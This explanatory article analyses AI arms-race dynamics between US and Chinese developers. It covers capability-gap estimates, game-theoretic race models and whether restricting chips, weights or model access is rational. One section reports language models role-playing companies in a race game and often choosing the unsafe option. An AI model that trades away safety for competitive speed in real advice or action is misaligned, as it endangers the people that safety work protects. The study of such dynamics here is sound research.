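# Arms-race dynamics in advanced AI development and whether restricting access is a rational response

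## What an AI race is and what restricting access means

An AI race is a competition to build advanced artificial intelligence in which each side speeds up mainly because it fears the other will get there first. The sides may be companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, or states, chiefly the United States and China. The worry is that racing makes developers less careful. Testing a system, guarding it against theft and learning how to control it all take time, and a less careful developer may overtake one that does this work.

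One response to an AI race is to restrict access, which means keeping chosen parties from the chips that AI needs, from a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), from use of the model, or from research findings. For example, a government may ban chip sales to a rival country, or a company may sell a model only to customers it has vetted. Another response is pacing, which means developing AI more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up. Restricting access appeals to governments in large part because they can restrict a rival without slowing their own developers. Whether it is rational depends on how much time it gains, what its drawbacks are and how the rival responds.

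### Who competes, and how far apart they are

In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, at the frontier, which is the highest level of capability anyone has reached. The ranking of their models changes within weeks. The firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests into one Intelligence Index. In late October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was first on the index with 58 points, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was second with 57, and Google's best model had 50. By 17 November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 was first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second, and Google had a model at 60. Claude Opus 5.5, which had been first three weeks earlier, was behind these three newer models with 59 points.

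Gul lists well over a dozen Chinese developers with their own families of models, from the startups DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai to giants such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, joined them in June 2026. Gul concludes that China would stay in the contest even if one or two of these firms stumbled. Shutting out a particular company may therefore do little to slow the country.

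Estimates of how far China trails vary with the date and the test. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, writes that some experts put the American lead at three years or more in late 2022. The research organisation Epoch AI, using its own index, later found that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

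On 16 July, Moonshot released Kimi K3. It beat the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see) in tests by the evaluator Arena, as reported in Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and Chow wrote that the lead had seemingly shrunk to weeks. Other results suggested that the lead was longer. Kimi K3 fell from third on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). It was also much weaker at hacking than at building websites. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while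 the most capable models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

Autumn estimates of how far Chinese models trail the leader disagree. Artificial Analysis scored the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 46 in October, 12 points behind the leader. The gap had been 3 points under the previous version of the index. Most of the increase probably comes from the new tests, so it is weak evidence that China slipped. But the new version relies more on private questions, which developers cannot train for, and that is some reason to trust the larger figure. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months.

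Other reports describe the gap between American and Chinese models as almost closed. Stanford University's AI Index called it "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model ahead by 2.7 percent, as Business Today (2026) reported in April. In October, an article in the state newspaper China Daily, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put the difference at around 3 percent. Such percentages can mislead. On Arena's general ranking, where users vote between answers from two unnamed models, the leader had 1,527 points in mid-November and the best Chinese model had 1,488, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese portal 凤凰网. That difference is also under 3 percent, and on the usual formula for such scores the leader would win only about 56 votes in 100 against the Chinese model. Yet 20 other entries, none of them Chinese, ranked between the two. Ordinary users asking ordinary questions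 do not notice much of the difference between two strong models. The lead that matters for security shows up on hard tasks, where the evidence seems to support a lead of several months, perhaps four to nine.

Späth (2026) argues in *The Great AI Game* that only the United States and China are in a race where coming first matters much. Other countries, in Späth's view, can get models good enough for most strategic purposes without building the best ones, because freely published models have kept catching up with the frontier within months.

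### The security dilemma

In an arms race, each side's effort matters mainly relative to the other's. If two states both double their missiles, they have spent a great deal but their relative strength has not changed. Ordinary commercial competition is different. A phone maker improves its phones because customers pay for better ones, and it would continue, though less eagerly, if its rival closed. By a useful test, an AI developer is racing if it would slow down once it knew for certain that its rival had.

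Political scientists explain such races with the security dilemma. A state that arms to protect itself makes its neighbour less safe, because the neighbour cannot be sure what the arms are for. The neighbour arms in turn, and the first state takes this as proof of hostile intent. Both end up poorer and in more danger, although neither wanted to attack. The dilemma is worst when the same tool can be used for attack and defence and outsiders cannot tell which use its owner intends.

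An AI model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or exploit them. In September 2026, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Claude and GPT as examples of systems that could help turn such flaws into weapons, ABC News reported. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers published by the think tank RAND, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so an inspector could verify a limit on AI only by prying into a state's military and economic secrets. Karl Mueller, also in the collection, adds that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI. A false belief that the rival is about to gain a decisive weapon could provoke an attack just as a true one could.

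Most AI competition mixes effort driven by fear with effort driven by profit. Anthropic and OpenAI have paying customers, and neither would stop if the other did. Gul describes China as more concerned with spreading AI through its economy than with reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most tasks. To the extent that this is true, part of the Chinese effort is not a race. Policies that reassure rivals can reduce the effort driven by fear, but they will do little about the effort driven by profit.

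### A two-player game

In a simple game that makes the structure precise, two developers each choose to restrain themselves or to race. The numbers are each developer's payoffs, which are the same for both, and higher is better.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

If its rival holds back, a side gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, the side gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better either way, so both race and get 2 each, though both would prefer the 3 each they would get if both held back. In this game, called the prisoner's dilemma, both sides racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices where neither side gains by changing its choice alone. A promise to hold back is worth little, since each side gains by breaking it even when the other keeps its word.

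Now suppose that if either side races, it risks a catastrophe that would strike both, with an expected loss of 2 for each. Subtracting 2 from each side's payoff in every outcome where at least one side races gives a different game.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | −1 |
| Race | 2 | 0 |

If the rival shows restraint, restraint now has the higher payoff, 3 against 2. If the rival races, racing is still better, 0 against −1. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. It has two equilibria, joint restraint and joint racing, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do.

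Whether a developer should restrain itself depends on how likely the rival is to do the same. Let *p* be the probability that the rival restrains, and let *c* be the loss from shared risk, which was 2 above. The expected payoff is 3*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) from restraint and *p*(4 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(2 − *c*) from racing. The difference is *pc* − 1, so restraint is the better choice when *p* is greater than 1/*c*. With a loss of 2, a developer should hold back if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to do the same. With a loss of 4, any probability above one in four is enough. With a loss below 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

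The two sides may disagree about the danger. If one thinks the risk is negligible, it sees the payoffs as those in the first table and races whatever the other does. The other side then does best to race too, however frightened it is, so persuading only one government of the danger is not enough. However, a second racer might increase the danger, whereas the table that includes the danger has the same loss of 2 whether one side races or both do. If the second racer raises that loss by more than 1, restraint becomes the better choice even against a rival who races.

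There is disagreement about which game better describes AI competition. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, hold that it resembles a stag hunt. They reason that one country's use of a model does not leave less of it for others, and that cooperation on trade and on avoiding dangerous mistakes leaves both better off. The argument is sound for commerce but weaker for military power, because two rivals cannot both have an advantage over each other. James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI would not free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation, so even a large lead would not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed rival. If so, racing while the other side holds back is worth less than it appears. If its payoff, the 4 in the first table, fell below 3, the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game even without assuming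 a catastrophe.

The game is crude because it has only one round and two moves, and it omits each side's speed and lead, which formal models of AI races include. But it shows how restricting access differs from an agreement. An agreement is meant to get both sides to hold back, while a restriction is meant to hold the rival back as the restricting side continues. That is the outcome in the table where one side gets the most and the other the least. The rival has strong reason to escape it, and may also conclude that the restricting side never meant to hold back, which lowers *p* in an assurance game.

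### What can be restricted

Hardware is the earliest point at which a government can step in. Training a leading model takes large numbers of specialised chips, and few companies can build the machines needed to make them. Chips are physical objects, so customs officers can in principle count them. But a ban works slowly, and a rival may learn to do without the banned chips. According to Gul, Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. Späth lists other scarce and unevenly spread inputs, including energy, data, cloud capacity and skilled people, and a state can try to deny a rival some of these too.

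A model's weights are the trained model stored as a file. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model on their own hardware, and no one can recall the copy. Some developers publish their models' weights, a practice known as open weights. Developers restrict access by keeping weights private and protecting them from theft. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that the growing hacking capabilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", The Decoder reported.

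Most people use a leading model over the internet, without access to its weights. The model runs on the developer's servers, and the developer decides who can use it. Babic and Wong give the example of OpenAI excluding Chinese users. Such restrictions are easy to reverse and to tailor, because the developer can admit a hospital but refuse an army, or cut off an account that is misused. They are vulnerable to distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities at lower cost. A customer who can ask enough questions can copy some of these abilities without obtaining the weights. American officials accuse Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale.

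Developers can also withhold findings, such as a better training method or a previously unknown flaw in common software. Findings are harder to withhold than files because others may discover them independently, and they know where to look once they hear that something is possible.

Finally, a developer can restrict access by delaying the whole release or by releasing in stages. Moonshot, for example, opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July.

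Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, limit what the other restrictions can achieve. By Epoch AI's measure, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026. The Decoder reported that the British institute estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. A company that keeps criminals from using its newest model therefore delays them by roughly that long, until someone publishes a model about as good. The delay may be longer for the most demanding abilities. In October, the best open-weight models scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis index, 26 points behind the leader.

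### Why a delayed release need not slow development

Delaying the release of AI models need not slow their development, though people often see it as caution about speed. Suppose a laboratory finishes a better model every month and releases each one two months later. The public then has technology that is two months old. If the laboratory extends the delay to eight months, the public gets nothing new for half a year and then stays eight months behind the laboratory, which still finishes a better model every month.

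Delaying a model's release might even speed up development. Staff can use the unreleased model to write code and run experiments for its successor, and chips that would have served customers are free for training. But the firm also forgoes sales revenue, which could slow development because training is expensive. The net effect depends on the firm's finances and on how useful the model is for research. A promise to delay release therefore doesn't commit a firm to slower development.

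Long waits before release also make the race harder to measure. CAISI's estimate of the Chinese lag compares the two countries' most capable publicly released models, and user votes and most published test scores also cover models available to outsiders. The true American lead is larger than these figures suggest if American firms hold finished models longer than Chinese firms do, and smaller if Chinese firms hold them longer. A government that knows this has to guess how capable its rival's unreleased models are, and under the security dilemma a cautious government will make a high estimate.

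### A yardstick for the cases

To compare restrictions as different as a chip ban and a withheld model, it helps to keep the same accounts for each. The following sum is bookkeeping, not a result from the literature:

net gain = (months of delay bought × value of each month) − (use forgone) − (cost of rivals' reactions)

Suppose a restriction delays a rival by 6 months, and each month of delay is worth 3 units. The restricting side and its customers lose 8 months of use, worth 1 unit a month. This loss can outlast the delay because rules tend to stay in force after the rival has caught up. The rival's reaction subtracts another 5 units, so the net result is 18 − 8 − 5 = +5. If the same restriction delays the rival by only 3 months, the net result is 9 − 8 − 5 = −4. The restriction breaks even at a delay of four and a third months.

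Each entry requires a judgement. The delay bought is the difference between when the rival gets the capability and when it would have got it without the restriction, and nobody observes the second date. An uncertain delay counts at its expected value, so an even chance of 6 months or nothing is worth −4, the same as a certain 3 months. The harm from reactions includes retaliation, lost cooperation, and the rival's new factories, which will remain after the restriction ends and weaken the next one.

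The value of a month is the most contested entry because it depends on how people use the time. A month may be worth a lot if defenders repair their software or researchers learn to control a system, but it may be worth nothing for safety if the leader only develops AI faster. Miles Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, fears that competition makes developers cut corners, which suggests that extra time is valuable if they use it to be more careful. Sarah Kreps argues in the same volume that the greater danger is a long period before AGI when states are unsure what their rivals can do and may miscalculate. On that view, a restriction that prolongs the period could make each month's value negative.

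The sum also depends on whose gains and losses it includes. In the example, the restricting side comes out 5 ahead. Suppose that of the 3 it gains each month, 2 are advantage over the rival and 1 is a reduction in danger that everyone shares. The rival loses that 2, so each month is worth only 1 to the two sides together, and the total is 6 − 8 − 5 = −7. The restriction is then rational for the side that imposes it but bad for the world.

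Withholding a model can also benefit the world while hurting the company that does it. For example, a company might withhold a dangerous model for six months, at a total cost to itself of 13 units. If each month is worth 3 units to the world, including 1 to the company, then after subtracting the cost, the world is 5 units better off and the company is 7 worse off. A company that considers only its own gains and losses will therefore release the model unless a government pays it to wait or makes its competitors wait too.

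## The 2013 race model: why rivals cut safety and when a lead helps

In the simple game above, both developers are equally good and each either races or holds back. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which some teams are ahead of others and each team decides how much safety to give up for speed. Several later models of AI races build on it. The 2013 model matters for access restriction because it shows when a lead makes the leader more careful, and most restrictions are meant to create or protect a lead.

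### How the model works

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number that it cannot change. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A weaker team can therefore beat a stronger one by taking fewer precautions.

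The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster that hits every team. With a safety level of 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%. The losing teams' precautions don't affect this risk because those teams never finish their AI.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. The number *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's safe victory. It ranges from 0, where the team does not care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

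A team's enmity is how much it would lose if a rival won, relative to how much it would lose in a disaster. Enmity therefore depends on fear of disaster as well as on hostility. If a government with an enmity of 0.6 learns that a disaster would be twice as bad for it as it had thought, its enmity falls to 0.3, even though it is no less hostile to its rival.

### Why the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity

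Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. Let *d* be the leader's lead in capability and *s* the leader's safety. If the laggard lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader's AI works times the value to the laggard of a rival's success. To overtake, the laggard has to make up the lead by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. It then wins, and its expected payoff is almost *s* − *d*. Overtaking is worthwhile if

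*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* > *d*/*e*.

The leader's payoff from winning equals its safety level, so it wants to be as safe as it can while still winning. If its safety goes above *d*/*e*, its lead divided by enmity, the laggard will overtake it. The leader therefore sets its safety at *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.5. The laggard gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by letting the leader win, and could get at most 0.2 by overtaking, so it has no reason to try. If the leader raised its safety to 0.7, the laggard would get 0.28 by letting it win but almost 0.4 by overtaking. The laggard never overtakes in equilibrium, but the threat keeps the leader from raising its safety above 0.5, so the chance of disaster stays at 50%.

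Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same level of enmity, but their calculation uses only the trailing team's. A leader with no enmity toward its rival still has to cut safety if the rival is desperate not to lose.

### What a restriction does to safety

Suppose the leader bans chip sales to the laggard, increasing its own lead from 0.3 to 0.4. If enmity stays at 0.6, the leader's safety rises from 0.5 to 0.67 and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 33%. But if the ban also raises enmity to 0.8, safety remains at 0.5. If enmity rises to 0.9, safety falls to 0.44, which is worse than before the ban. A restriction makes the race safer only if it increases the lead by a larger percentage than it increases enmity.

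If enmity does not change, the ban helps even the laggard. Its expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.27, because it was going to lose anyway and the winner is now less likely to cause a disaster. Real laggards rarely see the ban as helpful, because they think they might win. If enmity rises to 0.8, the laggard's expected payoff falls to 0.1.

In the model, a larger lead adds safety only until the lead equals enmity, at which point the leader is already taking complete precautions. Even below that limit, the leader uses a larger lead to be careful only because it has nothing else to gain from being ahead, which is not true of real companies.

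### More teams and more enmity

Armstrong and colleagues also work out the average chance of disaster before anyone knows who will be ahead. They assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and some maximum. A high maximum means that skill counts for more than cutting corners, which always makes the race safer. With a maximum of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

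| | Teams know no one's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. Some access restrictions erode trust, withhold technology and keep projects separate.

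More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The best two of five teams are likely to be closer together than the only two in a smaller race. A team that does not know its own capability is also less likely to win against more rivals, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. But more teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With a maximum capability of 10 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams but only 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a newer model in which splitting an industry's fixed resources among more firms also shifts effort from safety to speed.

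A restriction can reduce or increase the number of teams. It may force out a weak developer, or lead a government that had been content to buy foreign AI to fund its own.

### Why knowing more about rivals can raise the danger

The table shows that knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If two teams have an enmity of 1 and neither knows its own or the other's capability, both take complete precautions, because cutting corners is unlikely to decide the race. If both capabilities are known, the leader cuts safety when its lead is less than 1, which has a three in four chance of happening. Otherwise the leader takes complete precautions, as it would have done without the knowledge.

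A team that knows only its own capability takes the most risk when it knows it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. When every team's capability is known, two strong teams will also take risks if they are close in capability, and teams are close more often than they are all weak. So at high enmity, knowing every team's capability is more dangerous than knowing only one's own. At low enmity, knowing only one's own can be more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if they also know their rival's. Knowing neither is still safest, at 50%.

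This seems to favour secrecy, including long delays before a company reveals a new AI model. But the teams in the race model know how capabilities are distributed, so, unlike governments in a security dilemma, they do not suspect that a silent rival is unusually strong. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy can prevent the trust that agreements need.

### What changes when luck matters

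The team with the highest score always wins in the 2013 model, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their version, which has two states, a state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × score lead)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a score lead of 0.1, the chance of winning is 62% if *m* is 5 and 99% if *m* is 50. As *m* increases without limit, luck disappears and the leader's safety is again its lead divided by enmity.

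Luck usually makes the race safer, because cutting corners no longer guarantees victory. It also changes how information affects safety. In one set of simulations, with an enmity of 0.9, knowing both capabilities was more dangerous than knowing only one's own if *m* was above about 6. At that level, a score lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. In less decisive races, knowing both was safer, because a state that could see it was well ahead or well behind had less reason to take risks.

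Whether secrecy is dangerous therefore depends on how decisive the AI race is, which nobody has measured. Since the top-ranked model changes within weeks, a small lead currently seems to do little to determine who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive near the end, when developers know what they must do to finish. If so, openness about capabilities would help early in the race and do harm later.

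The missile race of the 1950s is an example of the danger of secrecy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union had four. This supports the idea that hidden capabilities can frighten a rival into racing, but it is weak evidence about safety because missile counts don't measure precautions.

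Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered what happens if the loser's precautions matter, for example because both sides test dangerous systems before either finishes. This makes the race more dangerous, because each side's caution slows only itself while the other side gets part of the benefit.

### What changes when teams can wait

Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once and cannot wait until they understand the technology better, so the model cannot be used to estimate the value of delay. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that move repeatedly. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. A state that waits may learn more, and one that reaches the highest level of knowledge can use the technology without risk.

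A larger lead is then not always safer. If enmity is moderate or the laggard has little chance of winning, the laggard waits, and the danger increases if it catches up. But when enmity is high and the laggard is capable, *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that the laggard gambles on a technology it does not yet understand, so catching up reduces the danger. In one example, a laggard that uses its best version has an 11% chance of causing a disaster, but once it has caught up, it can get the same performance with a 1% risk.

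A restriction could therefore leave a hostile rival in the most dangerous position, far enough behind to be desperate but close enough to have a chance. China's best models seem to trail by several months, so it looks more like this kind of rival than one that would give up. But Stafford and colleagues warn against using their result to justify widening or narrowing gaps between great powers, and think reducing enmity may work better. In their model, lower enmity never increased the danger, provided the two sides settled on the safest equilibrium available.

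Making the technology safer sometimes increased the overall chance of disaster. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always used their most powerful version if its risk of disaster was below about 17%. If the risk was above 20%, neither used the technology when one was ahead, and both used the weaker version when they were level. Safety research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely, because both states would then always use the most powerful version.

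The 2013 model also leaves out agreements and the spread of knowledge from leader to laggard. In a later model, *The IAEA Solution*, the leader shares some discoveries and in return the laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement because both sides do better by keeping it. Knowledge can also spread against the leader's wishes. If the laggard can copy the leader's AI models by distillation, part of the leader's extra effort raises both sides' capabilities without widening the lead.

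In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model pacing over time and find that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain, which is another reason to doubt that secrecy is safe. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues model the choices of states and find that states may pause out of self-interest if they are afraid enough of losing control of AI.

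### How people behave in a race game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play an online race game for money, with each player acting as a company. About 340 participants finished the game. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, and players who tied split it.

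The winner then faced a private risk of losing everything earned in the game. This risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

People chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted, before collecting the data, that people would be more careful at 90%. A group added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, chose Unsafe 64% of the time. People's willingness to gamble, measured beforehand in a separate task, did not predict their choices.

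The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and it does not prove that one player's move caused the other's. But it fits the idea that seeing one developer cut corners encourages others to do the same.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. If both players had just chosen Safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048) and was no longer significant when the analysis excluded first-round choices. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect was reversed, with players who were further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that holding a rival back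 will make it reckless.

It also did not test the central problem of the 2013 model, a disaster that harms everyone. Carelessness by the winner could hurt only the winner, and two players who both chose Unsafe earned more per round than two who both chose Safe. If a disaster could harm everyone, people might be more careful because they could ruin others, or less careful because others would share the harm.

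### How language models behave in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models and compared 420 records of their play with 340 from the human experiment. In the first five rounds, the models differed widely in how often they chose Unsafe:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
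| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but the rival's last move was by far the best predictor of what people did next and one of the weakest predictors of what GPT-5.4-nano did next. People also varied much more among themselves than most models did from game to game.

It is unclear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of them. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 37% of questions about the current state of the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs. Among the models whose instructions described the company's executive, changing that description from very cautious to very risk-seeking raised the share of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage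 points. The percentages in the table are therefore weak evidence of how any of these models would behave if a company asked it for advice in a real race.

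## When competing AI firms race and when they hold back

In the 2013 model, teams decide once how much safety to give up. In two models from autumn 2026, firms instead choose how fast to develop AI, so the models can show when firms would slow down. Both draw on earlier studies of patent races, which leave out the risk of disaster but explain much about how competitors respond to each other's progress.

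### Lessons from patent races

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models several identical firms that each pay for a chance to make a discovery, with the whole prize going to the first to make it. When more firms enter, each spends less because it is less likely to win, but the discovery comes sooner because more firms are trying. Together they spend more than is best for them as a group, since each ignores how its spending reduces the others' chances.

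Whether a trailing firm stays in the race depends on whether it can overtake the leader. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), model a race in which two firms would both lose money if neither quit. If the leader can see what its rival does and can always stay ahead, even a tiny lead makes the rival drop out at once. But if secrecy means that each firm learns of the other's progress only after a delay, the trailing firm may overtake before the leader can respond, so both keep racing.

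AI does not fit these conditions well, because the lead changes hands often and a firm in second place still has paying customers. A small visible lead is therefore unlikely to make a rival give up.

*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) finds that the leader works harder than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) also finds that both firms work harder once the follower has caught up. These results suggest that restricting access could slow both sides by widening the leader's lead.

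Experiments only partly support this. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), players of a patent-race game made the most effort when they were level. But *Racing with uncertainty*, a laboratory test of the Harris and Vickers model, found that leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and that the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened.

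### A race against a safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds a disaster that would hit both competitors. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1, so firms that go at full speed outrun it.

The progress of safety research sets a capability threshold, and there is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below it. Once that firm passes the threshold, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the risk may grow the further the firm goes. If the firms pause above the threshold, the danger remains until safety research catches up, because the dangerous model already exists.

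At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. Suppose α is 10% a year and β is 6%. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows by 4% a year. If both advance only as fast as the safety threshold, and *g* is 0.5, each firm's profit grows by only 2% a year, but there is no danger.

An income that starts at 1 a year and grows at a rate *x* is worth 1/(*r* + λ − *x*), where *r* is the discount rate and λ is the hazard of losing the income. The two ways of developing AI are therefore worth

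pacing together: 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))

racing together: 1 / (*r* + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if the hazard λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β). In the example, this threshold is 0.5 × 4% = 2% a year. With a discount rate of 12% and a hazard of 3%, pacing is worth 10 years of current profit and racing about 9.1. With a hazard of 1%, racing is worth 11.1 years, so both firms prefer it.

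The formula for racing assumes a constant hazard, but in the model the hazard can rise as the firms go further past the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh therefore use the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the changing hazard does.

The firms in this model care only about their own profits, so a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that killed many people would be too low to make them want to hold back, though everyone else might have good reason to want them to.

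### Why both firms may race when both would rather not

The 2% bar compares two outcomes that neither firm can choose alone, so it does not show whether either outcome is an equilibrium.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two plans. Under the racing plan, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing plan, firms that are level race up to the safety threshold and then move along it together. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up. The leader may go on racing for a while, but then waits for its rival or for safety research. The results depend on the effective hazard:

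| Effective hazard | In the example | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 2% a year | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
| From there to (1 − *g*)α | 2% to 5% | Either plan |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 5% | The pacing plan, but not the racing plan |

Below 2%, joint pacing breaks down because a firm that always races does at least as well as it would if both firms raced, whatever its rival does. It is always at the frontier, so its rival can never be ahead of it, and it faces the same danger as if both raced. Each firm therefore has a reason to stop pacing if racing together is worth more than pacing together.

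Pacing becomes an equilibrium when the hazard reaches 2%, but racing remains one until the hazard exceeds 5%. A leader that slows to the speed of safety research while its rival always races gives up 5% a year in profit growth and avoids the hazard only until the rival catches up. If both firms slow down, each also gains 3% because its rival's progress does less harm to its profit, which accounts for the gap between the two thresholds. When the hazard is between them, a firm wants to hold back only if the other will too, as in the assurance game.

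In one example, a firm with a small lead faces a rival that always races. If the firm waits for the rival to catch up and then races, its expected profit is 0.3396 times its current yearly profit. If it races immediately, the figure is 0.3448, only 1.5% more. The firm would wait if it expected the rival to hold back too.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin* that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis was asked in January 2026 about a pause that every competitor would join, and thought he would support it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also preferred such a pause, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

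Even under the pacing plan, a leader already far above the safety threshold keeps racing, because waiting would mean a long period of danger and lost growth. Cooperation is therefore easier before the firms have gone far past what they know how to control.

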